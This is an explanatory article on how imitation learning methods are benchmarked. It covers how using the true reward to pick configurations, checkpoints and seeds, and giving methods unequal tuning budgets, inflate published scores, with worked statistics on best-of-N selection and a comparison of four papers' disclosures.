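# Ground-truth reward leakage and unequal tuning budgets in comparisons of imitation learning methods

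## How imitation methods are scored and where the true reward enters

In imitation learning, a computer program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. This suits tasks such as driving, where people can show good behaviour far more easily than they can write a formula for it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the setting as one where the learner has expert recordings but observes no rewards, which are numerical signals of how well it is doing.

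Researchers mostly test imitation methods on simulated tasks that have a known true reward, because they need it to measure whether the imitation worked. They can also use this reward to choose settings, decide when to stop training and select which run to report. A published score may then be one that an ordinary user of the method, who lacks this reward, could not obtain. Researchers may also tune their own method at length and leave rival methods near their default settings. Both practices make it hard to tell from the literature which imitation methods work better.

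### Basic terms

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes the current state of the environment and outputs an action. For a walking robot, the state might be joint angles and speeds, and the action might be motor torques. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error approach from which imitation learning borrows many of its methods, the environment also gives a reward after each action, a number that measures how good the step was. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Environment return is the return computed with the benchmark's own, true reward.

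An imitation learner gets demonstrations instead of a reward. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) define a demonstration as one state paired with the action the teacher took in it, though many papers use the word for a whole recorded episode, or trajectory. In their formal model, the environment may have a reward function, but the learner has no access to it. They write that optimising a policy with this function "goes against the imitation learning paradigm".

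Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the network or of each learning step. A full set of them is a configuration. During training, the researcher saves copies of the policy at intervals, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint may not be the best, because performance can fall during training. A seed is the number that initializes the random number generator, which determines the network's initial weights and the other random elements of a run. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies of quite different quality.

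### Three families of method

Behavioural cloning (BC) treats imitation as supervised learning. The researcher trains the network on all the recorded pairs to predict the expert's action from the state, with no practice in the environment. When the trained policy acts on its own, a small mistake leads to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016) noted in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that BC therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

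Inverse reinforcement learning constructs a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning, and usually repeats the two steps many times. Too many reward functions meet this requirement. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2023, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*). Practical methods therefore add conditions, for example that the learner should visit each state and take each action about as often as the expert does.

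Adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced with their algorithm GAIL, replaces the explicit search for a reward with a classifier called the discriminator. By the usual convention, the discriminator D takes a state-action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the expert rather than the learner. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The current policy acts in the environment to produce new pairs, and the discriminator is updated to better separate them from the expert's. A formula such as −log(1 − D) turns the discriminator's output into a reward, and a reinforcement learning step changes the policy to earn more of it. If the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

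This design complicates tuning because the learned reward changes throughout training and differs from run to run. A policy with a higher learned return than one from another run is therefore not necessarily better. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, suspected that this was why learned return worked poorly for choosing between their adversarial runs. The true reward stays the same during training and across runs, which partly explains why researchers use it.

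### A typical benchmark study

Hopper, for example, is a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo with a built-in reward for moving forward. A researcher comparing imitation methods on Hopper first trains an expert on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, then records some of its episodes and removes the rewards from the recordings. Each imitation method receives the recordings and, if it learns by interacting with the environment, access to the simulator without the reward. After training, the researcher runs the resulting policies and computes their average environment return.

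Since returns on different robots have different scales, papers usually convert them to a normalised score. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) gives the common formula:

normalised score = (imitator's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

If a random policy earns 100, the expert 3,100 and the imitator 2,500, the score is 2,400 / 3,000 = 0.8.

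Ho and Ermon followed this procedure on nine control tasks. They trained the experts on the true cost (a reward with its sign reversed), gave the imitators varying numbers of trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, and plotted scores scaled so that the expert scores 1 and a random policy 0. The procedure has changed little. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave each method a single expert trajectory from the public dataset D4RL and a million steps of practice on four MuJoCo robots, and averaged the results over five seeds with ten evaluation episodes each. On a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert, their new method averaged 99.07, the strongest rival 92.51 and BC 4.56. Readers use tables like this to rank methods, but the tables give the scores of finished policies, and how much a ranking means depends on how the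 researchers arrived at those policies.

The standard procedure uses the true reward twice, and both uses are proper. The first is to train the expert, which stands in for a human who knows what the task is. The second is to score the final policy, which requires some measure of success. If the researcher has fixed every decision before scoring, no information about the reward can pass from the scores back into the policy, and the return measures how well someone with only the demonstrations would have done.

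Suppose instead that the researcher trains 25 configurations, computes the environment return of each and reports the best. The formula for the score is the same, but the researcher has now used the reward to pick the policy. A user with only demonstrations would not know which of the 25 policies to keep. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, because one may regard any parameter of a model as a hyperparameter. The paper is about image classifiers tested on kinds of image absent from the training data, but its argument also applies to imitation. A search that generates many policies and keeps the one with the highest return is a crude kind of reinforcement learning, so there is no sharp line between training on the reward and selecting by it.

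### Where the reward can leak in

Reward leakage is any use of the true reward, other than final scoring, that influences the policy a paper reports. Most such uses are forms of oracle selection, which means choosing a configuration, checkpoint or seed by its environment return. The alternative, proxy selection, uses a measure available without the reward, such as the distance between the states the learner visits and those in the demonstrations.

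The most familiar way for the true reward to enter is through the choice of hyperparameters. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration ten times during training and scored it by the highest average reward of the ten. The search therefore used the reward to choose both the settings and the best point within each run. The same paper notes that other configurations did about as well for the methods based on behavioural cloning, so the choice probably mattered less for them. Ho and Ermon's paper contains a milder case. They stopped training BC when its prediction error on held-out demonstrations stopped falling, a rule that needs no reward. For GAIL, they added a term favouring randomness on only one task, Reacher, where BC had beaten it. They disclosed the change and reported that it slightly improved the true score, but a user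 without the reward would have had no reason to make it.

Early stopping is the same choice, made among the checkpoints of a single run. On a physical robot, choosing by trial is laborious because somebody has to run every checkpoint repeatedly and watch what happens. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) therefore ranks checkpoints by their predictions on ten held-out successful trajectories. In simulation, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.83 with actual success, against −0.22 for plain squared prediction error. A usable proxy can therefore exist, but the obvious one can favour worse checkpoints. In a simulator, the true score of every checkpoint takes very little effort to compute, so it is more tempting to select by that score. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, selects checkpoints on the evaluation runs themselves and describes its figures as "an optimistic, best-observed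 estimate".

The benefit of choosing checkpoints by their true score varies a great deal. The household-robot benchmark *BiGym 2.0* (2026) compares each run's best checkpoint, out of about 20, with the mean of its last five. The best checkpoint scored between 5.5 and 13.6 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method. Part of that gap is real decline late in training. On the dishwasher-closing task, for example, runs of one method peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. In *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship-navigation benchmark, choosing checkpoints on the test months instead of an earlier month raised the main score by only 0.13 points on average. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *JaxNaviSim* uses selection on separate data as its baseline rather than a fixed rule. Researchers may lose little by not using the true score if they have a good substitute.

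The true reward can also leak through the choice of which random seeds to report. A researcher who trains ten runs of one configuration and reports only the three with the highest return has used the reward, even if every setting was fixed in advance.

It is harder to see how developers chose between variants of an algorithm. A new method is often selected from many versions with different loss functions or reward formulas. If the developers compared those versions by environment return, the true reward influenced the algorithm's design, but this won't appear in the table of hyperparameters. Developers can avoid this by ranking the versions without using return. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose 200 formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They ranked the formulas by the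 Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. The top-ranked formula reduced this distance by 20% compared with the best existing formula, and return rose by 12.5%.

The last route is early termination, which involves no selection. In many tasks an episode ends early when the robot falls, so if the learned reward is always positive, the learner collects more of it just by staying upright. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found signs that this kind of bias, more than imitation, drove much of the learning in such tasks.

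### The objection to oracle selection and the reply

Hussenot and colleagues argue against oracle selection on the grounds that if the reward were available for choosing hyperparameters, one could train a policy on it directly, and imitation would be unnecessary. Using demonstrations and reward together is a legitimate but separate problem, called reinforcement learning with demonstrations, with its own competing methods.

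The argument is strongest where the reward is either fully available or absent, but much practical work lies in between. A robotics team may have no formula for the reward at each step, yet be able to watch 20 trials and count the successes. That is enough to choose between a few policies but far too little to train one. Hussenot and colleagues limit their concern to tasks where such a success signal is missing, too costly or likely to bias the result. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) addresses offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset without practising in the environment. It treats selection by a limited number of real trials as a separate setting, provided that the number is reported. By that standard, leakage depends on what a paper claims its users will have. Selecting policies with an unlimited, unreported number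 of trials contradicts the premise that the reward is unknown, but 20 declared trials are part of the method.

Defenders of oracle selection can also reply that it measures a method's potential, and that a promising algorithm should not fail a test because nobody yet knows how to tune it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this much, and call algorithms without a selection rule possible "stepping-stones in a research agenda". *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) uses oracle tuning this way, as a kind of upper bound that separates methods able to solve a problem from those that are too rigid under any setting. Oracle selection also provides a benchmark for selection rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap between oracle selection and ordinary selection to measure possible leakage.

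An oracle score indicates whether some setting within the search range makes the method work, whereas a proxy score indicates what performance a user can expect with only the demonstrations. A method can have a high oracle score and a low proxy score, in which case it needs a better tuning rule before anyone can rely on it. The defence therefore justifies reporting oracle scores if they are labelled as such, but not presenting them as the performance of imitation without a reward or comparing them with baselines tuned by a proxy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz label their oracle results, allow each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test data, forbid early stopping on it, and still decline to call the procedure valid benchmarking.

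### Leakage, unequal budgets and seed selection

Leakage and unequal tuning can occur separately and need different remedies, though critics of benchmark practice often conflate them. Leakage means that the researcher used information the user of the method will not have. If a paper tries 25 configurations of every method and picks the best of each by environment return, the tuning budgets are equal but the true reward still leaks. This can also distort the ranking, because a method that is very sensitive to its settings gains more from a perfect selector than one that works with almost any settings. Equal budgets don't fix this, but selecting configurations by a proxy that doesn't use the true reward does.

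Tuning budgets can be unequal even when no true reward leaks. A paper might select configurations strictly by distance to the demonstrations, yet try 200 configurations of its own method and five of each rival. Jackson and colleagues observe that the resulting scores reflect tuning budgets as well as algorithm quality. Even when budgets are equal, the winner can depend on their size. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), the preference between two algorithms, CRR and BREMEN, reversed once the user could evaluate eight or more policies in the real environment. Jackson and colleagues would also count the range of allowed settings as part of the method, because a paper that proposes new ranges for each task is in effect proposing a new method each time.

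Choosing seeds by return leaks the reward, but it would mislead even in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known, because it presents lucky runs as typical. A lucky run may produce a good policy that is worth keeping, but a claim about a method is about the results people would typically get by running it again. Luck can also enter through the hyperparameter search, even if nobody discards a run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether one method might beat another only because its random search "got lucky", and repeated their entire study three times, with new hyperparameter configurations, initial weights and data splits, to measure how much the results varied.

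## How picking the best of many runs raises a score

Trying several configurations and reporting the best one gives a higher score, on average, than trying only one, even with the same method. The difference depends on the number of tries, how widely the scores vary and the criterion for choosing the best one. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a short formula accounts for all three factors.

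### The expected best of N tries

Suppose a researcher picks N configurations at random, trains a policy with each and records the scores. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The best score is at most x only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N because the runs are independent. With 13 runs, the best score has about an even chance of beating the 95th percentile of single scores, since 0.95^13 is 0.51.

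Now assume that the scores are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. Each score equals m + s·Z, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best score is the one with the largest Z, so

expected best of N = m + s · k(N)

where k(N) is the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. Written out, k(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a draw of at most z. A University of Washington table gives k(5) = 1.163 and k(25) = 1.965. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, computes the average distance between the largest and smallest of N draws, which by symmetry is twice k(N). Cook's value of 5.015 for 100 draws gives k(100) = 2.508. For quick estimates, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the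 expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer k(N) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which comes to 2.504 at N = 100.

Take two methods that are identical in every respect, with m = 0.60 and s = 0.15 on the normalised scale. If a researcher gives one of them 100 tries and the other five, their expected best scores are

0.60 + 0.15 × 2.508 = 0.976

0.60 + 0.15 × 1.163 = 0.774

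The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from the search budget, though it would look like a substantial advance in a results table. The method with 100 tries has a 95% chance (100/105) of getting the highest score, because the methods are identical and each of the 105 scores is equally likely to be the highest. This probability doesn't depend on the normal assumption.

The first few tries raise the expected best score fastest. Going from one try to five raises it by 1.16 standard deviations, and going from five to 100 adds only another 1.35. Leaving a rival method at its default settings can therefore put it at a severe disadvantage. If the default is no better than a random draw, the rival in this example scores 0.60, against 0.976 for the tuned method. A default that its developers tuned on similar tasks may do much better, but Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best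 Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, report that defaults are sometimes worse than a configuration picked at random.

### Choosing by an imperfect proxy

The calculation so far assumes oracle selection. Someone without the true reward has to choose by a proxy, and the configuration with the best proxy value is usually not the one with the highest return. Let r be the correlation between proxy and return across configurations, with the proxy's sign set so that higher is better. If the two are jointly normal, a configuration whose proxy value is z standard deviations above average has an expected return r·z standard deviations above average. The best of N proxy values is on average k(N) standard deviations above the mean, so

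expected return of the chosen configuration = m + r · s · k(N)

Oracle selection is the case r = 1. A proxy with r = 0 does no better than picking at random, and one with a negative r does worse. Across Kim and colleagues' checkpoints, squared prediction error had an r of −0.22. With that r, choosing among 25 configurations with m = 0.60 and s = 0.15 would give an expected score of 0.535.

By the same formula, picking the best run can reverse a ranking even when the budgets are equal. Suppose method A has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, method B has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and each gets 25 tries.

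| Correlation of proxy with return | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oracle selection) | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.747 | 0.749 |
| 0.3 | 0.688 | 0.729 |
| 0 (random choice) | 0.600 | 0.700 |

A wins by almost 0.10 under oracle selection, but B wins with a weak proxy because A's wider spread helps only when the selector is good. The two methods tie at r = 0.51, or at r = 0.40 with 100 tries each. A paper that selects by environment return would recommend A, which is the wrong choice for anyone whose proxy is below the tie point. In practice, r may also differ between the methods, because a proxy that works for behavioural cloning may not work for an adversarial method.

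The same arithmetic applies whenever a researcher selects on one measure and reports another, but the correlation between the measures can vary widely. Eggensperger and colleagues compared how fast configurations of logic-problem solvers ran on training problems and on separate test problems. For one solver, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99, so tuning carried over almost perfectly. In another case, where the test set consisted of problems too hard for the training set, the correlation among tuned configurations was only 0.15.

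### Luck that disappears on a retest

The score from a single training run depends on both the configuration's quality, meaning its average score over many seeds, and the luck of one seed. A researcher who keeps the highest of many such scores tends to pick a configuration that is both good and lucky. Its score then usually falls when someone runs it again with a new seed, an effect known as the winner's curse.

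Suppose quality varies across configurations with a standard deviation of 0.12, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.09. Variances add, so single-run scores have a variance of 0.0144 + 0.0081 = 0.0225 and a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples. The best of 25 single-seed runs again shows 0.895. However, quality accounts for only 0.0144 / 0.0225 = 64% of the variance, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead over the mean. If the researcher retrains the winning configuration with new seeds, the expected score is

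0.60 + 0.64 × 0.15 × 1.965 = 0.789

The missing 0.106 was luck. If every configuration were equally good, the whole lead would be luck. Training one configuration with ten seeds and averaging only the best three would overstate its typical score by 1.07 standard deviations of the seed noise, or 0.096 in this example.

Eggensperger and colleagues demonstrated the effect by tuning a randomized solver on a single problem, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. When their tuning program scored each configuration on one fixed seed, it quickly found configurations with the best tuning scores, but these did poorly on 1,000 new seeds. Using ten or 100 seeds was slower, but the tuning scores carried over better to new seeds. Starting with few seeds and adding more for promising configurations worked best.

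Using more seeds per configuration makes the winning score less inflated, but it isn't always the best use of computing time. With five seeds for each of the 25 configurations, the winner would score 0.849 in the search and 0.824 when retested. If the same 125 runs were spent on 125 configurations with one seed each, the winner would score about 0.99 in the search and about 0.85 when retested. A wide, noisy search is therefore a reasonable way to find good settings, as long as the researcher reports the retest score and not the search score.

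A retest on fresh seeds removes the effect of luck but not the effect of reward leakage. Anyone who uses the winning settings on the same benchmark should score about 0.789. On a new task with no known reward, a user would have to search again with a proxy. If that proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with configuration quality, the expected score is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.12 × 1.965 = 0.671. This is 0.224 below the published 0.895. Of that gap, 0.106 disappears on a retest, and the other 0.118 is performance that the winning settings achieve on the benchmark but that this user could not have found with the proxy. The 0.118 would be smaller if good settings carried over from the benchmark to the new task. A retest does not reveal this part of the gap, so a paper can follow good practice on seeds and still report scores that its users could not match on a new task.

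Retesting here means training again from scratch. A user who instead keeps the policy from a lucky run loses only the part of its high score that came from evaluating it on too few episodes.

### Scores as a function of budget

A best score is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries produced it, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that papers report the expected best score for every budget up to the one used. In one example, they tried 50 random configurations of each of two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected best score for budgets of up to about ten tries, and a neural network had the higher one for larger budgets. Reporting only the best of 50 for each classifier would have hidden logistic regression's advantage at small budgets.

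The curve needs no extra training runs. A researcher who has trained B random configurations sorts their scores from lowest to highest and estimates the expected best of n tries as a weighted average, in which the i-th score has the weight

(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n

The weight on the i-th score is the probability that it would be the highest of n random picks from the list, if the same run can be picked more than once. With three runs that scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a budget of two tries, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the estimate is 0.63.

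Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It can pick the same run twice, which wastes a try and would rarely happen in a real search. Averaging over the three possible pairs of different runs is unbiased and gives 0.70. In one of their simulations, with 25 runs per method, the bias put the worse of two classifiers ahead on average for budgets of 20 to 25. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample. When they repeatedly drew 15 to 30 runs from a pool of 100 for each of two classifiers, the unbiased version picked the wrong winner more often than the original. The choice matters little if B is much larger than n, so the safest course is to train many more configurations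 than the largest budget on the curve.

The uncertainty around these curves is easy to underestimate. Tang and colleagues tested the bootstrap, a standard way to build confidence intervals by resampling the observed runs. With 50 runs and a budget of 20, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands that hold for any distribution of scores and recommends plotting the median best score instead of the mean.

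Budget curves can also be used to estimate roughly how much tuning went into an older result. Dodge and colleagues needed 55 tries, or 18 days on a graphics processor, before the expected best score of a well-known question-answering model matched its published score. Its developers may have needed fewer, since they probably tuned by hand and with experience. Dodge and colleagues also note that when budgets are unequal, a win by the method with fewer tries would still hold if that method were given more, but a win by the method with more tries could be due to the method, the budget or both.

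In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to imitation learning. Their metric, RobustReward@N, is the expected validation reward of the best policy from N random configurations. They tested ADVISOR, a method that mixes imitation with reinforcement learning when the teacher can see more than the student. On each of nine small tasks, they trained 50 random configurations of each of 15 methods and plotted RobustReward@N for budgets up to 45. Their main table uses N = 10. On a task of crossing a grid with rivers of lava, where the maximum reward is 1, behavioural cloning from demonstrations scored 0.88 and GAIL scored 0.

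RobustReward@N deals with unequal budgets but not with leakage, because it assumes that the user can pick the best of the N policies by their true reward. That is fair to the methods in the study that train on the reward anyway, but it is oracle selection for pure imitation methods such as behavioural cloning. The measure also includes some luck, since each configuration ran with its own seed, which Weihs and colleagues describe as an implicit hyperparameter. A researcher could draw the equivalent curve for a proxy by averaging the return of whichever configuration has the best proxy value among N. Under the normal assumption, that curve would follow m + r·s·k(N).

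The main table also involves a second round of selection. It sorts the 15 methods into five groups and gives each group the score of its best member on each task. The ADVISOR group has four members, so each of its entries is picked from up to 40 tries, compared with ten for the group that contains only one reinforcement learning method. On the lava task, the ADVISOR group scores 0.96, but the basic version of ADVISOR scores 0.18, according to an appendix that lists every method separately. For another task, Weihs and colleagues did not use the reward for tuning. They tried 100 learning rates for behavioural cloning, a rival method, chose one by how closely the resulting policies matched the teacher's actions, and used it for every method.

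### Where the normal approximation fails

The normal formula leaves out the ceiling that real scores usually have. With m = 0.60 and s = 0.15, it predicts an expected best of 1.09 after 1,000 tries, which is above the expert's level. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, describe the highest scores better. They assume that quality falls away from the best configuration like the sides of a smooth hill, and that seeds add normal noise. Without the noise, the probability that a random configuration comes within a distance d of the best possible score is then proportional to d^(γ/2). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent directions in which the settings matter. The gap between the best configuration found and the best possible one therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the number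 of tries reduces the gap to a sixteenth if γ is 1, but only to a half if γ is 4.

Lourie and colleagues tested this on two language models and an image classifier, with 1,024 configurations of each, and it fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores. They also retrained several of the image classifier's configurations 128 times. Except for the worst configurations, each one's scores were close to normally distributed. This supports the split into quality and noise used above, although scores in adversarial imitation may be further from normal. Weihs and colleagues found GAIL "quite unstable" until they added several implementation details. Under the model, once a search gets close to the ceiling, further tries raise the winning score mainly through lucky seeds.

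When scores are skewed, the formula's estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose nine in ten configurations score 0 and the rest score 0.80. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the formula gives 0.55 for the best of 25. The correct expected value is 0.80 × (1 − 0.9^25) = 0.74. If nine in ten configurations score 0.80 and the rest score 0, the formula gives 1.19, but the best of 25 is almost certain to be 0.80.

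The formula also assumes independent tries. In an adaptive search, a program or a researcher uses the results of earlier tries to choose the next settings. This often finds good settings faster than random sampling, so k(N) may understate the gain. For checkpoints of a single run, the formula usually overstates the gain, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is s · √(1 − ρ) · k(N), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the gain.

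Giving two methods the same number of tries does not tune them equally if one has a larger or more difficult range of settings to search. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how often random configurations of language models came close to the best achievable result. This happened for 7.9% of configurations of models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% of configurations of models with 134 million. At these rates, ten random tries have a 56% chance of finding a good configuration for the small model and a 96% chance for the large one. Reaching a 95% chance would take 37 tries for the small model and ten for the large one.

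Researchers who already know roughly where good settings lie will search a narrower range and get a higher mean score across their runs. Dodge and colleagues doubt there is a simple way to correct for this. In Weihs and colleagues' study, all 15 methods had 50 tries on each task, but the search covered only the learning rate for GAIL and most forms of behavioural cloning, and three settings for two of the ADVISOR variants. Searching an extra setting can raise the best achievable score but can also make a good combination harder to find, so it isn't clear which methods this difference favoured.

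## What published papers disclose about tuning and selection

A reader needs to know how many configurations the researchers tried, how they chose among them and whether they scored the winner on fresh seeds to judge how much selection has raised a published score. There seems to be no systematic audit of how often imitation learning papers give this information. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) write, without giving counts, that deep reinforcement learning papers rarely report their tuning seeds and that many don't state how they obtained their hyperparameters. Henderson and colleagues had made similar criticisms earlier.

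The closest thing to a count comes from reinforcement learning for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examines the full text of 42 papers and finds evidence of repeated training runs in ten (one of the 15 on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents and related settings). In robotics, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes that the benchmark The Colosseum used one training seed and one evaluation seed per baseline. Another benchmark, RoboArena, ran thousands of trials but reported neither the number per policy nor confidence intervals. None of these findings concerns the selection criterion, which matters most for reward leakage.

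### Four imitation papers compared

The table below compares four imitation learning papers on five items. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) adapts an adversarial method to learn from stored experience. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) trains policies to beat the demonstrations on several cost measures at once. *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to predict a compressed version of its future camera image along with its next actions. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* introduces UfO, which learns from recordings of states without actions.

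These four are hand-picked illustrations. Most of the other recent papers discussed below came from searches for wording used to disclose such choices, so papers that disclose them are overrepresented. Neither group can show how common a practice is.

| Paper | Selection criterion | Search budget | Training seeds | Separate tuning and test seeds | Checkpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnob | Environment return, for the reward formula | Four formulas for the new method; baseline not stated | 10 | No, seed 0 serves for both | Whole learning curves |
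| Shah and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | "Not based on extensive hyperparameter tuning"; nearly the same settings for all methods | 3 | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text |
| Xu and colleagues | Success rate, for checkpoints | Five settings of the new method; two versions of one baseline | 3 | No, the same evaluations select and score | Best of 30, with three alternatives reported |
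| *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* | Not stated for UfO; environment return for one baseline | Not stated for UfO; five values for that baseline | Not stated | Yes, for that baseline | Not stated |

### A reward formula chosen by the true reward

Arnob's algorithm trains a reward network alongside the policy, and Arnob considered four ways to turn the network's output into the policy's reward. Two used log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, and two used the reward network's output directly. In each pair, one version used only the state and the other used the state and action. Arnob trained all four with seed 0 on CustomAnt, a simulated four-legged robot, and compared their environment returns. The direct, state-only version did best, and Arnob adopted it. Because the difference was "drastic",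 Arnob did not repeat the comparison with other seeds or environments.

Arnob's choice of formula is oracle selection of part of the algorithm itself. Luck is a smaller concern because one seed is unlikely to account for a drastic difference, although adversarial methods can be unstable enough that a second seed would have been worth running. The main comparison with a rival method also uses four other robots, so the formula had to work beyond CustomAnt, where Arnob picked it. The main curves average seeds 0 to 9, which include the tuning seed, but this overlap matters mainly for the CustomAnt results, since the same seed number on a different robot hardly reproduces the same luck.

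The true reward also indirectly determined the temperature used in Arnob's imitation experiments. This setting of the method's reinforcement learning algorithm controls how random the policy's actions are. When training the experts, Arnob compared a temperature fixed at 0.2 with one that the algorithm adjusts itself, and judged them by true return. The imitation experiments then reused whichever option had worked better for the expert, such as the fixed temperature for Hopper and the self-adjusting one for Ant. Training an expert on the true reward is proper, but the user of an imitation method receives the expert's recordings, not its tuned settings.

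### Best checkpoint or last checkpoint

Xu and colleagues compared their method with MIP, the same policy without the prediction of future images, on nine simulated manipulation tasks. They tested each run 30 times during training and reported its highest success rate. They call this rule standard in this literature and "optimistic by construction", and they recalculated the results under three rules that involve no selection.

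| Rule | MIP | New method | Gain | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 evaluations | 77.4 | 83.0 | 5.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Mean of last 5 | 63.1 | 68.4 | 5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Mean of all 30 | 62.8 | 67.5 | 4.7 | 8 of 9 |
| Last only | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5.1 | 5 of 9 |

Picking the best checkpoint raises both methods' success rates by about 15 percentage points and barely changes the gap between them. Much of that increase could be luck. Each evaluation seems to have used 40 episodes on most tasks. Over 40 independent episodes, a policy that succeeds 63% of the time has a standard error of 7.6 points, so the best of 30 evaluations would average 7.6 × 2.04 = 15.5 points too high even if the policy never changed. The effect of luck is probably smaller than this, because success rates on some tasks were close to 100% and every evaluation used the same seed. Still, the best checkpoint would probably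 score below 83% on new episodes.

The average gain is therefore fairly secure, but its consistency is less certain. If two methods were equally good, the probability of one of them winning all nine tasks would be only 0.004. Winning five of nine is what chance would produce. Xu and colleagues point out that the last-checkpoint rule uses a single evaluation of each run, so it is also the noisiest of the four. The two averaging rules give eight wins out of nine, which would have a probability of 0.04 if the methods were equally good.

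The bias cancelled here only because both methods followed the same rule. It would not cancel if a paper compared its own last-checkpoint scores with best-checkpoint scores copied from elsewhere. On these tasks, that mismatch would put an equally good new method about 15 points behind. This gives researchers a reason to keep using the optimistic rule, and Xu and colleagues say they kept it in their main tables for comparison with the literature.

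Other recent papers avoid choosing checkpoints by success. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) always uses the final checkpoint. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses the checkpoint that best predicts the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. A user without the reward could apply either rule, but the second can pick a poor checkpoint. Kim and colleagues found that a related measure, squared prediction error, had a slightly negative correlation with success. A rule that doesn't use the reward may therefore understate what the method can do.

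### Search tools, budgets and criteria

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* reports using Optuna, a hyperparameter search program, for all its searches. The paper lists the learning rates used for UfO, which differ between environments, but not the search objective or the number of trials. Optuna optimizes whatever objective the researcher gives it, so its use does not show whether the search relied on reward. The search leaked no reward if the objective was UfO's error in predicting the teacher's next state, but it was oracle selection if the objective was environment return.

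The paper is more specific about a baseline called MAHALO. For each environment, Gavenski and colleagues tried five values of a confidence threshold, chose the one with the highest environment return and tested it on separate seeds. They published both sets of returns, so readers can check for the winner's curse. Between tuning and testing, MAHALO's return fell by 11% on Hopper, 10% on Ant and 19% on Swimmer, rose by 5% on HalfCheetah and stayed at the maximum on a simple pendulum task. Most of these changes are falls, as the winner's curse predicts, but five tasks are too few to be conclusive.

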